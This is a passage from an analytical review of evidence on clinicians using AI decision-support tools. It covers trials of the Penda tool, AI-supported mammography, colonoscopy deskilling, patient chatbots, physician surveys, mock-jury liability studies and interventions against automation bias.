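The two results can differ in direction because the trial randomised clinicians, and the two groups saw different mixes of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is. The table illustrates this with the real patient numbers and invented failure rates.

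| | Failure rate with the tool | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman (1,088 and 401 patients) | 3% | 4% |
| Pipeline (90 and 585 patients) | 0.75% | 1% |
| Both clinics together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

In this example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group were at the clinic with the higher failure rate. The trial's report gives no failure rates by clinic, so this explanation is an inference. It fits the finding that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. But these estimates are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the overall result.

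The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison because the raw totals ignore differences between clinics. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, while the raw totals would allow about seven more. On either calculation, the trial makes it unlikely that the tool caused an extra treatment failure in every 100 patients. It doesn't rule out a small benefit or a smaller harm. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 per cent, which is a large effect to expect from software that mainly comments on notes.

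The trial provides much weaker evidence about severe harm. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. Independent reviewers found no case that the tool had caused. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could have fallen by 70 per cent or almost doubled. A trial would need about 125,000 patients to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in deaths and hospital admissions from 3.5 to 4.5 per 1,000, even before allowing for the grouping of patients by clinician. Agweyu and colleagues likewise estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They call the tool safe in their abstract, but in their discussion they warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

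Some features of the trial could have hidden a real effect. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

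### Better notes and unsafe alerts

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's consultations gave better ratings to clinicians who had the tool. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic use in patients with fever, or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The higher ratings may therefore reflect better record-keeping as much as better care.

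Better decisions may also make little difference to how patients fare within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A rough comparison of the two Penda studies supports his point. In the earlier study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, by the raters' count. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000, and the favourable end of its range was only 13. Most of the errors that doctors found in the notes evidently did not lead to a treatment failure within 14 days.

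The trial's experts also examined 1,000 consultations in which the tool had raised a red alert. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and neutral in 40. They rated it as unsafe or inappropriate in the other 42, though only somewhat in 31 of those. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 82 of the 1,000 cases had neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice, which the clinician had presumably not followed far enough. This tendency is the reverse of automation bias. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also showed it, but it was much stronger at Penda. A busy clinician may have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford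 a test.

A sample of red alerts cannot reveal problems that the tool failed to flag. In the study by Korom and colleagues, doctors found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, but also in 34 per cent of those that ended with a green one. A green tick could lead to errors of omission if clinicians stop looking for problems once they see it. Because the tool also ran silently for the comparison group, researchers could test this by comparing error rates in "green" visits between clinicians who saw the tick and those who did not.

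### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is easier to study on a large scale because many healthy people have the same test and registries record who later develops cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

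In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. It is not a chatbot, but its mistakes could lead radiologists to follow wrong advice or overlook cancers it failed to mark.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
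|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review that also reports 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists. The interval cancer rates are from HealthDay (2026), and the last two rows are from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

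Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, including some that radiologists missed. If radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI, these cancers should have been more common with it. Instead there were about 82 with AI and 93 without it, or 12 per cent fewer. A rough calculation from those counts gives a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore rules out a large rise in interval cancers but does not establish that AI reduced them.

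The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared later. Some of the other 1.2 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure, and telling them apart takes more years of follow-up.

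These results are consistent with the mammography experiment in which planted errors sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists in Sweden may also have followed the AI when it was wrong. The trial measured only the AI's net effect, and its correct advice at least made up for any errors it caused.

### Polish doctors' performance without AI

An AI tool could improve care while clinicians use it but weaken their skills for when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, but they still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those from the three months after, 1,443 in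 total.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen may search less actively when there is none. This would be a lasting form of the inattention that leads to errors of omission.

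However, the study compared two periods instead of randomly chosen groups of doctors, and had no centre that carried on without AI. The four centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, about 1,380 including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had not come to depend on AI. A stronger study would introduce the system at randomly chosen centres and test doctors' unaided performance at all centres, including those without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite the Polish result as a reason to study whether clinicians lose skills by relying on tools such as theirs.

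The earlier Penda study has some evidence of the opposite. The share of visits in which the first check of a section produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those without it. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. But they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a warning, and nobody tested them after taking the tool away. Penda's tool commented on work that clinicians had already done, whereas the colonoscopy system marked polyps while the doctors were still looking. That difference might affect whether people learn or lose skills, but no study has compared the two designs directly.

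### Chatbots that patients use before a visit

AI advice can also reach a doctor through the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. It interviewed patients before their appointment and wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone, 28.7 per cent less than the 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

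The researchers also checked whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to distinguish 576 notes on patients who had used PreA from 300 on patients who had not. The program did no better than chance, which the researchers call "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

That conclusion is too strong. The doctors could read the report only on the patient's phone, which the researchers chose to prevent copying into the notes. The result might be different for software that inserts its text into the record with one click. Depending on the part of the note, about 24 to 31 per cent of the doctors' entries were blank. When the diagnoses could be compared, the doctor's agreed with the chatbot's more than nine times in ten. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the report would write an ordinary-looking note about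 the wrong disease, and a program that looks for unusual notes would probably miss it. A better test would pick out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong and measure how often the doctor made the same mistake. The trial also did not measure patients' health, so it cannot show whether anything went wrong in the shorter consultations.

In an experiment at a hospital in Sichuan, only the patient received the chatbot's advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients a chatbot when they booked an appointment online. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits in June and early July 2025. Only 17 per cent of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still changed what doctors did:

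- The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 88.8 per cent among patients without access.
- The share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 22 per cent.

If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, its effect on them was about six times as large, a drop of 27 points in prescriptions (4.6/0.171). This estimate may be too high, because the hospital's message encouraging patients to prepare could have influenced some who never opened the chatbot.

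The changes match the advice in the chat logs. The chatbot attached a caution to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without caution in 94.5 per cent of the replies that discussed them. Six general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recommended tests far more freely than medicines when given the same opening messages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, because a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The difference may also partly reflect sound medicine, since a chatbot cannot examine anyone. But the models differed widely in how cautious they were about medicines, which suggests that developers' choices also matter.

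The effects appeared mainly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. Patients with access also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13 per cent of patients answered the survey and some estimates are imprecise. In the PreA trial, however, patients rated communication with the doctor more highly after using the chatbot. This may be because PreA gave the doctor a report, while doctors in Sichuan had not seen the advice their patients arrived with.

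Nobody knows whether the patients in Sichuan were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for people who needed the medicine. Patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference that was only marginally significant. Those who didn't return might have recovered, gone elsewhere or trusted the hospital less. To find out whether the chatbot prevented more bad prescriptions than good ones, independent doctors would have to judge a sample of visits from both groups without knowing which patients had access.

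## Surveys and mock juries: how doctors use AI and what the law rewards

Trials in clinics cover a few tools at a few sites, so they cannot show how widely doctors rely on AI or how they use it outside a study. Usage records and surveys provide some of this information. Experiments with mock juries are relevant because a doctor unsure about an AI's advice may also consider which mistake would be harder to defend in court.

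### How many doctors and patients use AI

The largest count comes from OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that answers clinicians' medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that a study of the tool's records, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Newsroom America's *Study* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 556,200. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians submitted 270 million queries over that period.

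Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9 per cent of the queries. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on a French-language blog about medical AI, reports that 33.1 per cent of queries concerned treatment and 13.9 per cent diagnosis. Most experiments with doctors who consult a chatbot have tested diagnosis, so they cover the less common use. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the doctor's field. Some of these were probably routine, such as a surgeon checking a patient's blood pressure medicine, but doctors are less likely to notice a wrong answer in a field they don't know well. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

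Surveys cover a wider range of tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) questioned 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). According to the survey's summary, over 80 per cent use AI at work, but the detailed results show that 72 per cent used at least one application and another 9 per cent were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024. About 30 per cent used AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17 per cent used it to help with diagnosis.

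By November 2026, more than half of US doctors were using AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that offers its own AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that the doctors still worried about accuracy and the effect on trainees.

About a third of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to the poll cited earlier from CARE-Bench. In the AMA survey, 30 per cent of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 per cent said most of their patients told them so, and 29 per cent had never had a patient mention it. A doctor may therefore be responding to a chatbot's suggestion without knowing it came from one.

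### What clinicians say about errors and checking

For *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI users online about hallucinations between September and December 2024. They call it a clinician survey, but only 23 of the 75 respondents were physicians, while 29, the largest group, were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. They do not explain how they recruited respondents. If they invited contacts who were already interested in AI, the answers may not represent doctors in general.

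In the survey, 37 respondents reported encountering hallucinations, and 51 people, or 85 per cent of those who answered the question, said they had checked the AI's output against other sources. Eleven said they had ignored the error and moved on. The counts are not quite consistent, since 38 people reported hallucinations in literature reviews alone. The figure of 37 may include only those who chose a high enough number on the survey's five-point scale.

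The wording of the question about checking matters more. People reported how they verified information "when you encountered a hallucination", so their answers cover only errors they had already noticed. Suppose a doctor reads 200 AI answers in a month and ten are wrong. She looks up the 20 that seem odd, and two of those are wrong. She can truthfully report that she cross-checks hallucinations, even though she missed eight of the ten errors.

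People can also report more checking than they do, because they remember the times they checked and know that professionals are expected to check. "Checking" may mean anything from opening a cited article to reading it closely enough to see that it does not support the claim. So the 85 per cent figure does not contradict the experiment in which junior clinicians caught only about one in six of a chatbot's hallucinations.

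Newer surveys do little to show how often doctors check AI answers. The AMA's published results cover what doctors use AI for, what worries them and what training they want, but not checking. Among respondents, 27 per cent had received no AI training, and only 11 per cent of those with some training had received "a lot". Software records of how often doctors open the cited sources, and how long they spend on them, would be a better measure of checking.

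### Who answers for a mistake

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, took the position in April 2024 that physicians are responsible for harm from AI. Doctors therefore cannot expect to escape discipline by blaming the software, much as Air Canada could not escape liability by blaming its chatbot. However, courts rather than medical boards award damages, and they have few precedents on medical AI.

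The public, too, seems to place the burden on doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls the result a "no-win" position, in which doctors must rely on tools they cannot inspect and take full responsibility for what happens. Radiologists were divided in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*: 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

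### Radiologists who overrule the AI

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants each read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a CT scan, either a brain bleed that caused permanent damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers varied whether an AI system had found the abnormality.

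When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality, but Bettelheim does not say how much less often. The reported percentages therefore don't show how much the radiologist's disagreement with the AI affected the verdicts, because some participants would have sided with the patient anyway.

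Participants were more lenient if they learned the AI's error rate. An example with invented numbers shows why the rate matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 normal scans. Of its 140 flags, 95 (68 per cent) are false alarms. Radiologists have to dismiss most of the flags to do their job well. But a patient without a bleed has no reason to sue over a dismissed flag, so a jury sees only the dismissals that turned out to be wrong.

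In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. The patient was a 50-year-old with a possible stroke who needed a scan to rule out bleeding before receiving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse (AJMC, 2026). In one version the radiologist read the scan once, and in the other the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again after the AI had flagged it. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for the one who read it twice.

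The second reading reduced blame by about 22 percentage points even though it didn't help the patient. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may be good practice anyway. But a second reading takes time, and a quick look done mainly for the record might give doctors much of the same legal protection.

### Doctors who reject treatment advice

Two experiments have tested how accepting or rejecting an AI's treatment advice affects judgments of a doctor's liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented 2,000 US adults with scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected the advice and the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US and German adults, and added German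 physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

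| Dose given | The AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

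Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that rejecting standard advice from the AI lowered a doctor's ratings. But a doctor who rejects it departs from both the AI and normal practice, so that comparison mixes two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates them. Among US adults, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points, whether the dose was standard (5.45 − 5.03) or not (5.16 − 4.74). Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. On these figures, agreeing with the AI protected a doctor at least as well as following normal practice.

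The physicians' ratings show the same tendency, though less clearly. Agreement with the AI raised their ratings by 0.76 points when the dose was non-standard, but the 0.24-point difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. German adults, by contrast, reacted to the AI mainly when the doctor gave the standard dose.

The paper describes accepting and rejecting the AI's advice as equivalent when the AI recommended the non-standard dose. The evidence supports this well for US adults, among whom accepting the advice added at most about 0.36 points. The evidence is weaker for the physicians, for whom the upper limit is 0.67 points, nearly as large as the penalty for rejecting standard advice.

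### Which way the law pushes a doctor in doubt

When an AI flags a bleed on a scan that a radiologist thinks is normal, deferring to the AI is legally safer for her, even if she is fairly sure of her own reading. If she overrules it and is wrong, the flag becomes evidence against her, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images. Deferring to a wrong flag usually leads to another scan, which seldom results in a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he fears more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves.

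Deferring to the AI can be right for the patient too, since an unnecessary scan does less harm than a missed bleed. Deferring is harder to defend in the stroke case, where a false alarm could lead doctors to withhold t-PA from a patient who needs it.

The legal pressure is weaker when the AI flags nothing. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed looks better to jurors than one who overruled a correct flag. The law therefore gives radiologists little extra reason to search scans the AI hasn't flagged, where errors of omission are likely.

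Doctors also face a legal risk when they follow AI advice that proves wrong. The medical boards still hold the physician responsible, and mock jurors did not automatically excuse doctors who had accepted the AI's recommendation. The experiments on treatment used a system that the hospital had adopted. A doctor who followed a dose recommended by a consumer chatbot might get less sympathy, though neither experiment tested this.

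In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both treatment experiments, advises doctors to accept standard AI advice unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong, and suggests accepting non-standard advice when in doubt. But he says a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

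Doctors can avoid lawsuits by preventing injuries. Suppose that in 1,000 doubtful cases, following the AI would injure four patients and overruling it on good grounds would injure two. Suppose also that every injured patient sues, and that patients win 50 per cent of cases against doctors who followed the AI and 75 per cent against those who overruled it. The doctors would then lose an average of 2 cases by following the AI and 1.5 by overruling it. With these odds, overruling the AI is legally safer if it prevents more than a third of the injuries. Preventing that many requires doctors to judge well when the AI is wrong, and the experiments with doctors suggest that many are only moderately good at this.

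### From mock juries to real courts

Random assignment makes the differences between groups in these experiments fairly trustworthy, but the percentages do not predict how often doctors will lose. Participants read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end without a jury verdict. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, which courts cannot do with jurors.

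Deliberation could make the effects larger. If a jury of 12 followed the majority of its members' first opinions, a radiologist blamed by 75 per cent of individuals would lose about 95 per cent of the time, and one blamed by 53 per cent would lose about 47 per cent of the time. The gap would grow from 22 points among individuals to 48 points among juries. Real juries usually need more than a bare majority, and a persuasive juror can change the others' minds, so the actual effect could be quite different.

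These studies also measure jurors' opinions without testing whether those opinions affect doctors' decisions. Doctors do care about liability. In the AMA survey, 31 per cent ranked clear liability rules as the regulatory change that would most increase their trust in AI. To test whether legal risk makes doctors defer to AI, researchers could give them the same cases and AI advice, and vary only what they are told about liability.

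The rules may change before anyone runs that experiment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group. Under the bill, states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without a human supervising each case. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

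In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. These laws would relieve doctors of blame for errors they had little chance of catching. But if they protected only doctors who followed bad advice, and not those who wrongly overruled good advice, they would give doctors who doubted the AI another reason to defer to it. A law could reduce that problem by protecting doctors who recorded sound reasons for their decision, whether or not they followed the AI.

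## Trials of ways to make doctors catch AI errors

A good safeguard against automation bias makes doctors reject wrong advice more often without making them follow right advice less often. To show that doctors got better at telling the two apart, a trial has to report both how often they rejected wrong advice and how often they followed right advice, but many trials report only one of these rates or an average score that mixes them.

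### General warnings

The simplest measure is a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read an argument for the one they had rejected, presented as ChatGPT's, and could then switch. They switched 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

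The students rejected about 85 per cent of the advice anyway, so the warning could do little to make them take less of it. Doctors who trust a chatbot more might react differently. The result is also imprecise, and the warning could have halved the odds of switching diagnosis or more than doubled them. The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment tested whether a warning makes people take less advice, not whether it helps them find errors.

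In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies, most of them outside medicine, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and a warning mainly addresses the doubt. In one of the studies they describe, Spearing and colleagues found that a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the false claims they read. In another, Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems. All three reduced acceptance of wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after a bad decision.

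More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three domains, these people became better at spotting its errors and at deciding when to rely on it. A clinic like Penda's could tell its staff, for example, that the tool often misreads abbreviations. However, someone has to find these weak spots first, and the list may go out of date when the developer changes the model.

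### A traffic light for each recommendation

The Lahore team that had planted errors in GPT-4o's advice went on to test a warning about the individual case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors. All had trained in using AI, which had not been enough to protect doctors in the first trial. They worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Doctors in the treatment group also saw two cues:

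- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes;
- a numerical rating and a coloured light for the recommendation itself.

The software sets the light's colour by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard questions, orange if it is higher but below 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

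Doctors given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but an average over six cases cannot show whether they became better at spotting wrong advice or just more distrustful of all advice. If the cues made doctors distrust everything, they might gain 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lose 5 on cases with sound advice. Their average would then rise by 7.5 points if half the advice were wrong, as in the trial, but fall by 3.75 if one recommendation in 20 were wrong. Separate scores for the sound and flawed cases would show whether the doctors had become more selective.

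The light also depends on the rating models detecting the error. The following ratings are invented and assume that ChatGPT answers 80 per cent of the standard questions correctly.

| Recommendation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and all three models recognise it | 30 | 40 | 35 | 35 | Red |
| Wrong, and GPT-5.1 makes the same mistake | 70 | 75 | 98 | 81 | Orange |
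| Wrong, and all three make the same mistake | 95 | 90 | 97 | 94 | Orange |
| Right | 95 | 90 | 97 | 94 | Orange |

When all three models share the mistake, the doctor sees the same light as for correct advice. The light may do worse with natural errors than it did with the planted ones in the trial. Planted errors are probably the easiest kind to catch, because researchers put them into the text and GPT-5.1 might never have made them itself. A model's own mistakes often come from gaps in its knowledge, and it would use the same knowledge to rate the answer. Models from other companies help only where their gaps differ.

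The colour rule would also wrongly give the correct recommendation in the last row a red light if a better version of ChatGPT scored 95 per cent on the standard questions, because that recommendation's average is only 94 per cent.

Doctors in the treatment group always saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. This matters in practice because the accuracy figure takes almost no work to display, while the light requires three models to rate every recommendation. A trial with four groups, shown neither cue, only the accuracy figure, only the light, or both, could separate the effects.

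### Confidence displays

Software can also show how confident the AI is in its advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only two that tested this with clinicians. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it showed high confidence, possibly because of automation bias. Such a display could be harmful with the chatbots in the psychiatric triage audit, because those chatbots expressed high confidence in all their dangerous answers.

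Even an accurate confidence score may not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, as intended, but made no better decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so knowing that the AI's confidence was low didn't help them find a better answer. A doctor in that position needs a colleague's opinion or another test. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept AI answers, but no more accurate.

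Some trials measure trust instead of accuracy. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors assessed an AI system's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When the software also showed where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The display may have shown them where to look, but automation bias would also increase trust and shorten reviews. These results therefore do not show whether the doctors caught more errors.

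### Asking doctors for their own answer first

Doctors who write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, which should stop them from anchoring on the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then gave the AI both the case and their answer. The AI could also compare the two analyses and comment on each diagnosis.

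| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

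This result may be only weak evidence against asking doctors to answer first, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI was better than the doctors at these cases. Whichever order made doctors follow the AI more closely would therefore tend to produce higher scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find the AI's answer more persuasive when they see it first, though they did not test this directly. Among the doctors who answered first, the AI's analysis raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases and lowered them in 8 per cent.

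The trial has clearer evidence that the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first, and 48 per cent of the time when it had received the doctor's answer, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Software could keep the two opinions independent by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

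In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the order of work with a failing AI. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The participants had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

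Answering first did not help. In the last set, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. A rough confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the published figures, is −2 to 27 percentage points, so the gap is weak evidence that answering first did harm. But the unaided answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate over the four sets, which means they gave up right answers they had just entered.

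Participants' confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96 per cent figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. The Lahore trial showed doctors an accuracy figure to make them more careful, but a high figure could have the opposite effect when a tool starts to fail.

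One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues tested the order of work and also found better performance when the AI's answer came first. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer first increased deference but did not significantly change final accuracy. Answering before seeing the AI's answer may still help doctors keep their skills, but none of these trials shows that it protects patients from wrong advice.

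### Forced reflection

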